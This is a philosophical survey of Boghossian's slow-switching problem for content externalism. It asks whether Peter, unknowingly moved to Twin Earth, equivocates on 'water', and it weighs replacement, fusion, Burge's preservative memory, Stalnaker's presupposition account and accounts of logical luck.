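Deference gives replacement less support than Tye suggests, because Peter has deferred to two communities. When he repeats something his mother told him about water, he is repeating something he learned while deferring to speakers on Earth. To establish replacement, Tye must also claim that a person's present community determines the content of everything she learned before she joined it.

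Boghossian had already raised a problem for replacement in 1989. Suppose that Peter knew on Earth that water is wet. If he has forgotten nothing, he still knows it. The move did not damage his brain, so he has forgotten nothing. But he no longer has the concept of water, so he cannot now know that water is wet. It seems to follow that he never knew it, even on Earth. Tye replies that "forget" has two senses, which Sven Bernecker calls narrow and wide forgetting. In narrow forgetting, the brain loses information. In wide forgetting, the brain keeps all its information, but the person loses the concept she needs because her surroundings change. Peter has forgotten in the wide sense but not the narrow one, so the argument fails. A drawback of this reply is that a person can forget what she knew about water even though her brain has lost no information.

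De Sá Pereira defended a similar view in 2016 with a story from his own childhood. People where he grew up believed in a single kind of big cat called the "ounce", and he once followed the tracks of a "brown ounce", which was a puma. After learning at university that no such species exists, he pointed to a jaguar in a zoo and told his son that he had once followed the footprints of that animal, only brown. His brain had lost nothing, yet what he said was false. But the words "that animal" are enough to explain the mistake, because they refer to the jaguar in the cage. His memory of the tracks may have been about a puma, or about "ounces", all along.

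His other argument relies on David Kaplan's rule that we should evaluate an argument's premises and conclusion in the same context. Suppose a woman reasons at two o'clock that it is raining now and that if it is raining now she will stay at home, so she will stay at home. Her reasoning is still valid if the rain stops by six. In the same way, de Sá Pereira said, we should give all of Peter's words the contents they have on Twin Earth, where he does his reasoning. But Kaplan devised the rule for words like "now" and "here", which by their meaning pick out different things in different contexts. In *Dangerous Liaisons*, de Sá Pereira (2019) himself argues that "water" is not such a word, and he also gives up replacement.

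The third account is fusion, on which the two concepts merge. It uses François Recanati's model of concepts as mental files. A person opens a file when she first encounters something and adds what she learns from further encounters. Peter never notices that he has encountered a second liquid, so he has one file for both. Recanati does not clearly endorse this account, as de Sá Pereira admits. He does hold that such representations are transparent to the thinker, which Ball disputes in *Indexicality, Transparency, and Mental Files*.

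Jane Heal gives a reason to take some mixing seriously. She observes that a few days after the move, Peter would explain "water" by mentioning what he bathed in last week, what he skated on last winter and what is in his glass now. She holds that the switch is complete only when samples from the new planet replace the old ones as the standard for what deserves the name. Until then, it is hard to say that Peter has one concept or the other.

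All of these accounts rest on views about meaning. In *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, Richardson complains that Boghossian and the critics of his memory argument have both overlooked the science of memory.

### Burge's link between uses of a concept

Burge accepts cohabitation, so he grants that Peter has both concepts, but he says that Peter does not switch between them during an argument. He explains that because reasoning takes time, Peter has to hold on to one premise while he thinks of the next, and to both while he draws the conclusion. Burge calls this capacity purely preservative memory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* contrasts it with remembering an experience, such as blowing out the candles at one's fourteenth birthday party, and with remembering a fact. Purely preservative memory preserves an earlier thought, with its content and warrant,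 so that later steps can rely on it. Without it, a thinker would have to find new support for a premise every time she used it, and no reasoning could get beyond its first step.

A causal connection preserves the content of Peter's thought over time. He does not preserve it by working out what the thought was about and then looking for the same thing again. If he did, he might find the wrong liquid. He needs no opinion about which content is preserved, and he does not need to check that the connection is working. Burge thinks people have an entitlement to rely on memory and reasoning, meaning they are warranted in relying on these capacities without evidence that they are reliable.

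Burge proposes that a later use of a concept can take its content from an earlier one, as a pronoun takes its reference from a noun, and that this happens when Peter repeats the word "water". Boghossian quotes a version of the argument about floating in which Sainsbury and Tye replace the second "water" with the pronoun "it". The "it" has to stand for whatever the first "water" stood for, so the two would match even if Peter were completely wrong about which liquid that was.

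The link turns the argument about Lake Taupo from an invalid argument into a valid one with a false premise. If Peter starts with the lake, "Pavarotti" refers to the man from Earth throughout, and Peter is wrong to think he heard that man yesterday. If he starts with the concert, the name refers to the local singer throughout, and Peter is wrong about who swam in the lake. Either way, he makes an error of fact rather than of reasoning, so the distinction between the two still holds.

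### The argument under each account

The table below applies the accounts to the argument about floating, on the assumption that "Pavarotti" always refers to the singer from Earth, so that only the reference of "water" can vary. The general premise is that anyone who floats on water gets wet, and the memory premise is that Pavarotti has floated on water.

| Account | "Water" in the general premise | "Water" in the memory premise | Valid? | Premise in trouble |
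|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohabitation without a link | Twater | Water | No | Neither |
| Cohabitation with Burge's link, memory first | Water | Water | Yes | Neither |
| Cohabitation with Burge's link, general remark first | Twater | Twater | Yes | The memory premise is false |
| Replacement | Twater | Twater | Yes | The memory premise is false |
| Fusion, if the concept covers both liquids together | Water and twater | Water and twater | Yes | The memory premise is false |
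| Fusion, if the concept covers either liquid | Water or twater | Water or twater | Yes | Neither |
| No determinate content | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Both are doubtful |

De Sá Pereira lets the reference of "Pavarotti" change along with that of "water". Under replacement, Peter's memory premise then becomes the claim that Twin Pavarotti once floated on twater, and de Sá Pereira counts this as false. But Twin Pavarotti has lived all his life on Twin Earth and has probably floated in a swimming pool there, which would make the premise true. It would be better to say that Peter has no evidence for the premise, since he saw a different man in a different liquid.

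Fusion works for liquids if the merged concept covers either of them, because Pavarotti did float on something that is water or twater. It doesn't work for singers if Peter's concept applies to either man. One of the two swam in Lake Taupo and the singer he heard is one of the two, but it doesn't follow that the singer he heard ever swam there. The argument is still invalid, and Peter still cannot tell. The fusion theorist can avoid this only if the merged name fails to refer properly to anyone.

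The last row of the table is close to that position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Recanati holds that Peter's confusion leaves neither occurrence of "Pavarotti" with a determinate reference. If so, Peter does not equivocate, because equivocation requires two different determinate contents. T. Parent, who wrote the entry, objects that Boghossian's story stipulates a slow switch, and so stipulates that the second "Pavarotti" refers to the local singer. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because Boghossian can stipulate where Peter lived and for how long, but the theories disagree about what Peter's words came to mean as a result. A more serious worry is that an argument is hard to call valid if its terms have no determinate reference, so Peter's reasoning may still have a logical fault even if he does not equivocate.

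### Which use sets the content?

The link guarantees that two uses match, but it doesn't determine which of them sets the content for both. Heal's example is a man who has moved to Twin Earth and says that water is the only thing he drinks now, although many years ago he drank water fortified with gin. If we start with the first "water", which concerns the liquid he drinks now, both uses mean twater. If we start with the second, which expresses a memory of Earth, both mean water. Both interpretations respect the link, and Heal thinks that the better one may depend on our purposes.

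A pronoun normally comes after its noun, so Burge's defender could say that the earlier use fixes the reference of the later one. But then Peter can change what his argument is about by reordering his premises, though in logic their order makes no difference. In the table, starting with the memory gives him a sound argument about water, while starting with the general remark gives him an unsound one about twater.

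In 2005, Sanford Goldberg tentatively proposed that, by default, we should interpret a traveller's words by his present surroundings. Several things can override the default: he may have arrived only recently, his reason for a belief may make sense only if the belief concerns the old planet, or he may mean to report a particular event that in fact happened there. Goldberg thinks that either of the last two is enough if the traveller, on learning about the switch, would also reject the Twin Earth interpretation of what he said. If we apply these rules to Peter's premises one at a time, the equivocation comes back. He means to report a particular swim, which happened on Earth, and if someone told him about the switch he would presumably say that he meant the man he saw in the lake. Nothing overrides the default for the concert. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Goldberg among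 the philosophers who deny that Peter refers to two men. Anyone who accepts both this denial and the rules has to say that being in the same argument can override the rules.

### Beliefs that meet for the first time

The comparison with pronouns works best when Peter forms his second premise while he is reasoning. He recalls Pavarotti floating in the lake and then thinks that anyone who floats on water gets wet, and it is natural to think that he means the liquid he has just been thinking about. But people often reason from beliefs they already hold. Laura Schroeter, in a passage de Sá Pereira quotes, points out that premises may be "formed independently and only subsequently put together in conscious thought". Peter formed his belief about the lake years ago on Earth, and his belief about the singer at last night's concert. Each had its content before he first considered them together, and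 neither got it from the other.

Burge's defender can answer that an argument consists of the thoughts a person has while arguing, not the beliefs she had stored. By the time Peter turns to the concert, he is already thinking about Pavarotti and intends to go on thinking about the same man, so his new thought takes its content from the one before. This makes the argument valid, but the thought that the singer he heard yesterday is Pavarotti is then no longer the belief he formed at the concert. That belief was true, and the posters, the programme and the voice supported it. The thought in his argument is about a man on another planet, and it is false. Purely preservative memory was supposed to bring earlier thoughts into reasoning with their content and warrant intact. Here it would do this for the belief about the lake, but the belief about the concert would lose both.

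Schroeter (2007), in *The illusion of transparency*, rejects the assumption behind the link. Burge and most others agree that, in certain cases, a rational person cannot be wrong to treat two elements of her thought as standing for the same thing. Schroeter argues that this immunity to error is an illusion and that externalists can do without it.

In *Common-Sense Rationalism about Univocal Reasoning*, Burge's doctoral student Struble (2012) agrees with Burge that a thinker can avoid equivocation a priori, but only in a normal environment. He thinks that reason can give two thoughts the function of sharing a content by connecting both to the same set of abilities for recognising and thinking about a thing. In normal surroundings those abilities keep both thoughts about the same thing, so the contents match. In very abnormal surroundings, the causes of the two thoughts may differ so much that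 they override reason's contribution, and a rational person equivocates. Struble rejects Krista Lawlor's attempt to base the warrant on our habit of sorting information by the thing it concerns, because we may be able to tell by reflection that we sort carefully, but not that we sort accurately.

Struble's position is easier to defend than Burge's because it does not need the link to hold regardless of how Peter acquired his beliefs. How much he concedes depends on how rare the abnormal cases are. He calls them quite abnormal and complex, which is fair for secret journeys between planets. But if Boghossian is right that people acquire two concepts for one word whenever they move between groups that use it differently, as with "billion" in Britain and America, the exceptions are part of ordinary life.

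### Does Peter know which argument he is giving?

De Sá Pereira argues that even if the link always holds, Peter is badly placed because he is blind to his own reasoning. When the word "water" in Peter's argument means water throughout, the argument is valid and sound. When it means twater throughout, the argument is valid but has a false premise. One argument cannot be both sound and unsound, so there must be two arguments. The link therefore keeps Peter's reasoning valid but leaves him unable to tell by reflection which argument he is giving. De Sá Pereira concludes that good reasoning depends partly on the environment, which puts him among those who think that Peter is unlucky.

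Burge's defenders have a good answer to part of this. Boghossian asked for a priori knowledge of validity, and both arguments are valid. Peter does not know whether his argument is sound, but soundness depends on whether the premises are true, and nobody expects to learn by reflection that a pure memory of a swim is accurate. Similarly, a detective can reason correctly from a witness's lie without being able to tell by reflection that the premise is false.

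They can also say that Peter knows which argument he is giving, since he can make one of Burge's self-verifying judgements about each step. He cannot tell a thought about water from the one he would have had about twater, but De Sá Pereira himself denies that knowledge of one's own thoughts requires this. In his example, someone sees a yellow cube, and later sees a different but exactly similar cube in the same place. That person may form a separate concept of each cube and be unable to tell the concepts apart by introspection, and De Sá Pereira thinks this would be so even if content were entirely inside the head. He uses the example against Boghossian's demand for transparency, but it also weakens his own objection. If Peter can know what he is thinking without being able to distinguish it from every similar thought, he can also know which argument he is giving without being able to distinguish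 it from every similar one.

The objection keeps some force when Peter uses the conclusion of one argument as a premise in another. Suppose that on Monday he starts from a memory of Earth and reaches a conclusion about water. On Tuesday he starts from his kitchen tap and needs Monday's conclusion as a further premise. To keep Tuesday's argument valid, the link has to turn that conclusion into one about twater, which Monday's reasoning did not establish. Each argument is valid by itself, but the knowledge Peter thinks he is accumulating does not carry over from one to the next, and he cannot find this out by checking either of them.

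Replacement avoids this problem, at least after Peter has settled in, because he has only one concept to use on both days. But neither replacement nor the link helps with failures to notice that two thoughts share a content, such as Paul's with "chat" and "cat". Nobody has moved Paul, so he has lost no concept, and he doesn't treat the second word as continuing his use of the first.

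## The reply that the mistake is a false assumption, not bad logic

Tye and Burge rescue Peter's logic by denying that "water" changes its content between his premises. Other externalists let the content change and say that Peter's argument, as he states it, is incomplete. People rarely state everything they rely on when they reason. A woman who thinks "the shop closes at five, so I have ten minutes" is relying on a belief about the time, and if her watch is slow, she has a false belief but has done nothing illogical. Perhaps Peter relies in the same way on an identity presupposition, the unstated assumption that the thing he speaks of in one premise is the thing he speaks of in the other. With the contents written out and the presupposition added, his argument about the lakes is:

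- There was *water* in that lake.
- There is *twater* in this lake.
- *Twater* is *water*. (unstated)
- So there is *water* in both lakes.

This argument is valid, and Peter's only mistake is the false assumption he never stated. On this account he commits no fallacy, so Illogical Peter is again the claim in Boghossian's triad to give up.

### Schiffer's answer

Stephen Schiffer replied to Boghossian in 1992, in the same volume as the original paper. He took up Boghossian's supposition that we think in an inner language, where a sign could be ambiguous even though each use of it is not. Boghossian credits Schiffer with first proposing that a word keeps one content throughout an argument, a view Burge later developed.

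In the Lake Taupo argument, this makes the false assumption explicit, because Peter's second premise, that the singer he heard yesterday is Pavarotti, is itself an identity claim.

Neither premise of the argument about the lakes identifies one thing with another. Schiffer's approach can make "there is water in this lake" false, but only by changing the content of Peter's belief, as Burge's link does. If the belief is about twater and true, then both stated premises are true, and any false premise must be unstated.

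### Two ships in a harbour

Stalnaker gives an account of this sort in *Our Knowledge of the Internal World* (2008). His example is a man called John who is looking at a harbour. A large building blocks the middle of his view. To the left of it he sees the bow of a ship, and to the right he sees a stern. He takes them for the two ends of one ship, but they belong to different ships, and the shorter one hides the other's stern. John reasons:

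- This ship (he points to the bow) is an aircraft carrier.
- This ship (he points to the stern) is British.
- So there is a British aircraft carrier in the harbour.

Both premises are true and the conclusion is false. It looks as if John has confused the thought that one ship is an aircraft carrier with the thought that the other one is, which would be a logical blunder. Stalnaker thinks John's reasoning is best described as relying on a suppressed premise, that this ship is that one. The premise is false, but it makes the argument valid.

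John can assume that there is only one ship without having considered and dismissed the possibility of two, and without anything in his brain encoding that assumption. Stalnaker says that we presuppose most things "simply by not recognizing the possibilities in which the presuppositions are false". Someone walking downstairs in the morning presupposes that the stairs are still there, though she has never considered the question. When a theorist writes out "this ship is that one" as a premise, the sentence is part of the theorist's description of John.

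In every possibility that John takes seriously, one long ship runs behind the building, so "this ship is an aircraft carrier" and "that ship is an aircraft carrier" are true in exactly the same cases. His premise about the bow leaves only the possibilities in which the ship is a carrier, and his premise about the stern removes those in which it isn't British. The conclusion is true in all the possibilities that remain, so John reasons correctly within the range he considers. But the actual harbour has two ships, which puts it outside that range. If we include harbours with two ships, the two sentences about carriers can differ in truth, and John's premises no longer guarantee his conclusion.

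This seems to be the right diagnosis of John, who could correct his mistake by getting a better view of the harbour, without learning any logic. But if theorists can add premises freely, they can excuse anyone's bad logic. Suppose a student argues that all cats are mammals and Rex is a mammal, so Rex is a cat. If we credit him with the suppressed premise that all mammals are cats, his argument becomes valid. So Stalnaker needs a reason to credit John with a presupposition, and that reason must not apply to the student. His remarks suggest a test. If someone told John that this ship is an aircraft carrier and that one isn't, he would understand and wouldn't take it for a contradiction.

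### Can Peter presuppose that twater is water?

Stalnaker doesn't discuss Peter's case directly. He gives four less fantastic variants, two with names and two with words like "this" and "tomorrow", and treats them differently depending on the circumstances. So Boghossian applies the treatment of the ships to Peter and argues that it fails.

John can point to the bow and then to the stern, so he has two ways of picking out what he takes to be one ship. Peter has only the word "water". If we tell him "this stuff is water and not water", meaning a different liquid each time, he will hear a contradiction. After a long explanation, he could understand us and see that it was in question whether the liquids were the same, so we might say he presupposes that they are. Boghossian compares this with a mathematician who gives an incomplete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, not realising that it depends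 on the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, which she may never have thought about. With enough teaching she would accept the conjecture, but it is odd to say she was presupposing it all along.

He also objects that the proposal is circular. We excuse Peter from a simple logical error because he was presupposing something, and we credit him with that presupposition because, after instruction, he would rationally accept that the liquids differ. But on the traditional account, his acceptance is rational partly because he reaches it without simple logical errors. So we have to know whether Peter is free of such errors before we can use the presupposition to show that he is.

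In his 2015 paper, Boghossian asks whether Peter himself could think the identity, and argues that he couldn't do so deliberately. Anyone who has two concepts can normally combine them at will. Someone with the concepts of coriander and diamond, for example, can ask whether coriander is diamond. Peter is supposed to have the concepts of water and twater, but he can't deliberately ask whether one is the other, because he thinks he has only one concept. If he happened to think that twater is water, he would believe he had thought that water is water. Adding such a premise would also seem absurd to him, because his two uses of "water" seem to him to be plainly about the same stuff.

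This is a strong case against treating the false assumption as one of Peter's own thoughts. It is weaker against Stalnaker, who says that the theorist supplies the premise. Peter has never considered that the two lakes might hold different liquids, and he doesn't need a concept of twater to overlook that possibility. We can also describe what he takes for granted in words he would understand, namely that the liquid in the lake he remembers is the same as the liquid in front of him. He could deny this without contradicting himself, so with this wording he passes the same test as John. Another advantage of the wording is that the assumption could have been true. If water is H2O and twater is XYZ, twater could not have been water, but two lakes could have held the same liquid.

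Boghossian allows that Peter might think "this is that" of the two liquids, but sets that thought aside. This restriction matters more for some arguments than for others. In the argument about the lakes, each premise is about a particular lake, so Peter can pick out the liquids separately. But he also reasons from the general premise that anyone who floats on water gets wet, which isn't about any particular lake. To use what he takes for granted about the lakes, he needs to connect one of the liquids with the one his general premise is about. As far as he can tell, only the word "water" connects them.

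Leaving the presupposition to the theorist also makes it less clear what the presupposition explains. Bozickovic reports a complaint from Schroeter (2013). Stalnaker describes a mind by a set of possibilities, but we need to know which facts make one set a better description than another. They might be facts about the person's history, his relations to things around him, or what is going on inside him. Without an answer, we can describe John as logical, but we don't know what about him makes that description correct.

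### When one ship looks like two

Bozickovic describes a woman who makes the opposite mistake to John's, taking the two ends of one ship for two ships. If the contents of her thoughts depend on which ship she is looking at, her premises entail that there is a British aircraft carrier in the harbour, a conclusion she declines to draw.

A false presupposition can explain why John drew a conclusion that didn't follow from his premises, as Stalnaker proposed, but it can't explain why she refused to draw one that did follow from hers. Suppose she falsely presupposes that this ship is not that one. Adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid, so the conclusion still follows. And because they are the same ship, her premises now include the claim that a ship is not identical to itself. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, including the conclusion she refused to draw.

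Stalnaker handles this kind of case differently, using an example from John Perry. A man in Oakland points to the bow of an aircraft carrier, where the name is visible, and tells a visitor "This is the *Enterprise*". She believes him. Then he points to a stern several blocks away and says "That is the *Enterprise*", and she doesn't believe him. Stalnaker says we can't separate the content of her beliefs from the context in which she holds them. The visitor allows for harbours with two ships, so we should describe her beliefs using a range of possibilities that includes such harbours. Within that range, "this is an aircraft carrier" and "that is an aircraft carrier" have different contents. The argument from the first to the second is therefore invalid, and she is right not to accept it.

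This works, but Bozickovic thinks it concedes more than Stalnaker intended. In each case the theorist looks at how many ships the thinker takes there to be, and then chooses contents to fit. That number is a fact about what is going on inside her, and it can differ from the number in the harbour. He suggests we simply say that the woman has two concepts of one ship, and that John has one concept that he applies to two ships. He doesn't think this refutes Stalnaker's externalism, and Stalnaker could reply that he needs real ships and liquids to describe the possibilities a person has in mind. But Boghossian was asking about the contents that depend on which ship or liquid a person has been dealing with, and on Stalnaker's treatment those contents do very little to determine whether anyone is reasoning well.

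### The regress of identity premises

John Campbell published an argument in 1987 that affects anyone who hopes to repair reasoning by adding premises. Here is the general form of John's argument with the missing premise included:

1. *a* is F.
2. *b* is G.
3. *a* is *b*.
4. So something is both F and G.

This is valid only if "*a*" stands for the same thing in line 3 as it does in line 1, and "*b*" stands for the same thing in line 3 as it does in line 2. Nothing in the argument states this. If sameness always has to be stated, we need two more premises, and they contain new occurrences of "*a*" and "*b*" that have to match the old ones. The table numbers the occurrences so that we can keep track of them:

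| Round | Premises added | Matches still unstated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | *a*₁ with *b*₁ |
| 1 | *a*₂ is *b*₂ | *a*₁ with *a*₂; *b*₂ with *b*₁ |
| 2 | *a*₃ is *a*₄; *b*₃ is *b*₄ | *a*₁ with *a*₃; *a*₄ with *a*₂; *b*₂ with *b*₃; *b*₄ with *b*₁ |
| 3 | Four more | Eight |

Each new premise states one match and creates two more, so after *n* rounds there are 2ⁿ unstated matches. Nobody could finish an argument this way. At some point a thinker has to take two occurrences as standing for the same thing without a premise to that effect.

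The same problem arises for Peter. "Twater is water" helps him only if its "twater" matches the "twater" in his premise about the lake in front of him, and its "water" matches the "water" in his memory. A theorist can ensure this by using two different words, but Peter has one word for both liquids and can't tell whether its occurrences match.

Rachel Goodman makes a further point in *Confusion and Explanation* using the novelist George Eliot, whose real name was Mary Ann Evans. Suppose someone argues that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* and Mary Ann Evans was born in Nuneaton, so the author of *Middlemarch* was born in Nuneaton. This argument isn't formally valid. Adding the premise "George Eliot is Mary Ann Evans" makes it valid, but adding "George Eliot is George Eliot" doesn't. Yet if a name contributes only the person it refers to, the two premises have the same content, so something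 besides what they refer to must make the difference. Goodman concludes that our thoughts must somehow encode that they are about the same thing, and that giving them more things to refer to can't achieve this.

Goodman is arguing against Elmar Unnsteinsson, who thinks that confusing two things is a matter of false belief. In his example, he buys his daughter two identical teddy bears so that he can wash one while she plays with the other. The daughter thinks there is only one bear and calls it Malcolm. According to Unnsteinsson, she believes that one bear is the other, although she doesn't represent this to herself and may not be able to. Goodman is willing to grant that she has such a belief, but argues that it doesn't help. If the belief encodes only what it refers to, the regress starts again. If it also encodes a match with her other beliefs, then those beliefs could have encoded the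 match directly, so the extra belief is unnecessary.

In *Inference and identity* (2024), Unnsteinsson replies that the regress is a problem only for written or spoken arguments. A mind may treat two things as one because of a built-in rule, just as it may go from "if p then q" and "p" to "q" without first stating that the step is allowed. It may also use an unconscious belief that the two things are the same, with built-in rules determining what follows from that belief. He says that "*a* is *b*" and "*a* is *a*" can have the same reference and still play different roles in reasoning, because "*a* is *a*" contains the same part twice.

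This stops the regress, but it relies on a recurring part, which is one of the ways Goodman says thoughts might encode that they are about the same thing. She seems to be right that identity beliefs alone can't stop the regress.

Unnsteinsson has a better argument on another point. He coins the word "fregentical" for two things that are related in every way short of identity, which might include sharing a mental label or being tracked by the thinker as one object. From "*a* is F", "*b* is G" and "*a* is fregentical to *b*", it doesn't follow that anything is both F and G. John's two ships are connected in his mind as closely as any two things could be, but neither is a British aircraft carrier.

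### What can take the place of the premise

If thinkers can't state every match, something else has to replace the missing premise. Philosophers have proposed several candidates, and for each we can ask whether it would stop Peter from equivocating or only explain why he doesn't notice.

**Trading on identity** is Campbell's phrase for reasoning from "*a* is F" and "*a* is G" to "something is both F and G" without an identity premise. In *Trading on Identity and Singular Thought*, Goodman gives the example of someone who looks at a snooker ball and thinks that it is red and that it is round. They can conclude directly that something is red and round, because the two beliefs are already connected. An argument with an added identity premise also trades on identity, because it relies on the names in that premise matching the names elsewhere in the argument.

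Campbell's explanation is that the two thoughts share a Fregean sense. Others appeal to mental files. According to a lecture summary from the Collège de France, two terms belong to one file if and only if the thinker may legitimately combine what she believes under each, as she does in this kind of inference. *Transparent Coreference* adds that someone who uses the same file twice is bound to know that she has referred to the same thing twice, if she has referred to anything at all.

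That proviso matters for Peter. If his file contains information about two liquids, he may not succeed in referring to either, and he can't find this out by looking in the file. Bozickovic reports a related objection by Jessica Brown to philosophers who, like Campbell, combine Fregean senses with externalism. They hold that a rational person can always recognise a simple valid argument as valid, but they have to admit that she can't always recognise a simple invalid one as invalid, which is what Peter needs to do.

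So trading on identity explains why Peter sees no gap in his argument, but it doesn't stop him from equivocating. Goodman distinguishes this kind of inference from the processes that make it possible, which sort incoming information by what it is about. Good sorting makes equivocation less common, but the method that worked for Peter on Earth will still put information about both liquids in one file.

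Schroeter emphasises the appearance of sameness. In an example that Boghossian quotes, you think "Bush smirks" and "Bush swaggers", and conclude that someone both smirks and swaggers. You don't check whether it is the same Bush, because "your thoughts simply present themselves to you as co-referential". Schroeter thinks this appearance can mislead even a rational person. Peter's uses of "water" also appear to refer to the same liquid, but they don't. Her account explains very well why he doesn't notice, but it isn't meant to show that he can avoid the mistake. According to Bozickovic, she thinks we can describe Peter as having one mental file for both liquids without supposing he has any special access to what the file refers to.

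Coordination comes from Kit Fine's *Semantic Relationism* (2007). Two occurrences of a name are coordinated when it is part of the content of the thoughts, taken together, that they are about the same thing. Because coordination is a relation between occurrences, we can't find it by examining either thought alone. From "George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*" and "George Eliot was born in Nuneaton", we can infer that someone who wrote *Middlemarch* was born in Nuneaton, because the name recurs. If the second thought is instead "Mary Ann Evans was born in Nuneaton", the inference needs the further premise that Evans is Eliot, whether or not we already know this.

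Coordination explains the reverse case, where adding a premise failed. The woman's thoughts about the bow and the stern are about the same ship but aren't coordinated, so she has no valid argument to overlook. Similarly, Kripke's Peter can believe that Paderewski is a great pianist and that Paderewski is not a great pianist without contradicting himself, because the two occurrences of the name aren't coordinated.

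It does less for the Peter who was moved to Twin Earth. If occurrences can be coordinated only when they stand for the same thing, then his uses of "water" aren't coordinated, so his argument is invalid and he has no way of telling. If coordination depends only on how he connects the occurrences, then they are coordinated and his argument has a valid form. But then John's argument about the ships also has a valid form, even though its premises are true and its conclusion is false. To prevent equivocation, an externalist would have to add that coordinated occurrences take their content from one another. That is Burge's link again, and it has the same difficulty with beliefs that Peter formed years apart.

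## The reply that a rational thinker can equivocate

The replies so far try to show that Peter commits no fallacy. De Sá Pereira calls such replies exculpations. In *Unsafe reasoning*, Faria (2009) finds that they rest on an assumption David Sosa had stated in 2005, that people can in principle avoid invalid arguments however little they know about the world.

Some externalists give up this assumption. They agree with Boghossian that Peter equivocates and could not discover this by reflection, but they remain externalists. John Collins, in a 2008 paper (abstract on PhilArchive), calls a logical mistake that is not the thinker's fault a "brute logical error." Philosophers who think such mistakes happen disagree about Peter. Some say he reasons badly through bad luck. Others say that rational people don't need to know when two of their thoughts share a content, or that Peter has good grounds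 for his conclusion even though it doesn't follow from his premises.

### Luck in logic

Suppose two drivers each run a red light on an empty street. One gets home safely, but a child runs out in front of the other and he hits her. The two men were equally careless, yet most people judge the second more harshly. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this sort of case famous in 1976 under the name "moral luck". Faria cites a similar idea in English law. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the defendants' reservoir made a neighbour's old mine shaft collapse. The court held them liable for the damage even though it found that they had not been negligent.

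Sorensen (1998), in *Logical Luck*, extends the idea to reasoning and argues that some logical misdeeds are unavoidable. Lack of control often excuses a thinker, but not always, for reasons Williams gave in discussing moral luck.

Sorensen distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic equivocation. His example of the intrinsic kind is an old textbook fallacy: the end of a thing is its perfection; death is the end of life; so death is the perfection of life. Anyone who reasons this way could notice that "end" means a purpose in one premise and a finish in the other. The extrinsic kind depends on the thinker's surroundings. Someone thinks "it is hot here" and "it is humid here", and concludes that it is hot and humid here. If she has moved between the two thoughts without noticing, her conclusion doesn't follow. Internalists have to accept this example too, since nobody can tell by introspection where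 they are. Sorensen therefore thinks undetectable equivocation is no special problem for externalists.

De Sá Pereira accepts that Peter equivocates but still finds this answer too quick. He argues that, since "water" isn't a word like "here", Boghossian could exempt "here" from his demand for transparency and still apply it to "water".

He also doubts that the two kinds of equivocation can be distinguished. Imagine two English-speaking communities that have never been in contact. In one, "end" means only a purpose, and in the other it means only a finish. A man moves from the first to the second without realising it. He remembers his father saying that the end of a thing is its perfection, learns from his new neighbours that death is the end of life, and concludes that death is the perfection of life. His argument has the same words as the textbook fallacy, but he can't find the mistake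 by reflection. De Sá Pereira concludes that if every concept depends on the thinker's surroundings, there is no fact about which equivocations are intrinsic.

This doesn't follow. We can still ask whether a particular reasoner could separate the two senses by thinking about them. The student with the textbook could, and the traveller couldn't. De Sá Pereira replies that Sorensen can't use this test, because Sorensen objects to judging rationality by an individual's own psychology. But we can use the test to sort mistakes into two kinds without saying that it settles who is rational.

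De Sá Pereira held in 2019 that only a thinker's formal abilities are in the head. Peter has learned the rule for applying a general claim to a particular case, and he tries to follow it. Whether he succeeds depends on what his words stand for, which depends on where he has been. From his own point of view he has done nothing wrong, but from a social point of view his argument is invalid.

### Two dogs in a front yard

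Faria thinks that stories about secret journeys have misled philosophers. The storyteller stipulates that the traveller can't discover what has happened to him, so the traveller obviously deserves an excuse. It is then easy to conclude that everyone who equivocates without knowing it does too.

In the example Faria prefers, he stops one afternoon to pet a golden retriever in a neighbour's front yard, and he walks home thinking that it is a very friendly dog. Two days later he sees a golden retriever in the same yard. It ignores his whistling and runs about barking at the trees, and he thinks that it is a very restless dog. He concludes that there is a dog in the neighbourhood that is both friendly and restless. But his neighbour breeds golden retrievers, and Faria has met two from one litter. Harry is friendly and calm, while Barry is restless and rather unfriendly. There are no other dogs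 nearby, so the conclusion is false.

If everyone on the street knows what the neighbour does for a living, Faria ought to have thought of it. In another example, a man leaves an empty glass on his desk and goes out for a haircut. He comes back to a full glass and infers that the glass that was empty is now full, although he knows that the housemaid often replaces a dirty glass with a fresh one. Faria compares such people with defendants in a paper by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who plead that they just didn't think and get the answer "But you ought to have thought."

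So Faria distinguishes excusable from inexcusable ignorance. Peter's is excusable because he had no way of learning about his move. The owner of a run-down house may not know that the ceiling is about to fall, but he could easily have found out, so he has no excuse. Faria admits that he hasn't said exactly when information is accessible enough for ignorance to be inexcusable, and accepts that he still needs to.

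The dog example also shows how much ordinary logic presupposes. We can infer that there is a blonde Canadian from "Laura is Canadian" and "Laura is blonde", provided that both sentences are about the same Laura, but no rule of logic guarantees that they are. Faria says that we may be entitled to presuppose such things, perhaps even a priori, but that only experience could show them to be true. He therefore accepts the result that Boghossian found intolerable. To avoid his fallacy about the dogs, he would have had to ask the neighbour, which is an empirical inquiry.

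In *Time, Thought, and Vulnerability*, Faria (2021) discusses a choice that Joseph Camp had described. When someone draws a false conclusion from what look like true beliefs, we can credit her with the true beliefs and say that her logic failed, or credit her with a false belief and say that her logic was valid. We usually do the second, because we realise that she lacked information. Faria thinks the choice is harder when the information was easily available.

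In *Dangerous Liaisons*, De Sá Pereira accepted that Peter's reasoning was invalid. In *The Role of Externalism in Unsafe but Rational Reasoning* (2024), he says instead that thinkers like Peter reason validly from a tacit false premise. Faria allows such a premise only when the thinker could see by reflection that she was thinking of the thing in two ways, such as "the dog I met on Tuesday" and "the dog I met on Friday". De Sá Pereira objects that this asks too much of simple reasoners. A three-year-old whose mother comforts him on Monday and whose nanny comforts him on Friday may take the nanny for his mother and conclude that Mommy loves him. He never asks himself whether the same person came both times, but nobody would call him irrational.

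De Sá Pereira also appeals to an experiment in which Tibbetts and colleagues trained paper wasps on five stimuli arranged in order, presenting only neighbouring pairs. When the wasps then had to choose between the second and the fourth, which they had never seen together, they chose the second more often. This is good evidence that wasps can combine what they learn on separate occasions. It has little bearing on equivocation, since nobody swapped one of the stimuli for a lookalike. Faria blames people who could have reflected on their premises and didn't, so wasps and small children are poor examples if neither can reflect on their premises.

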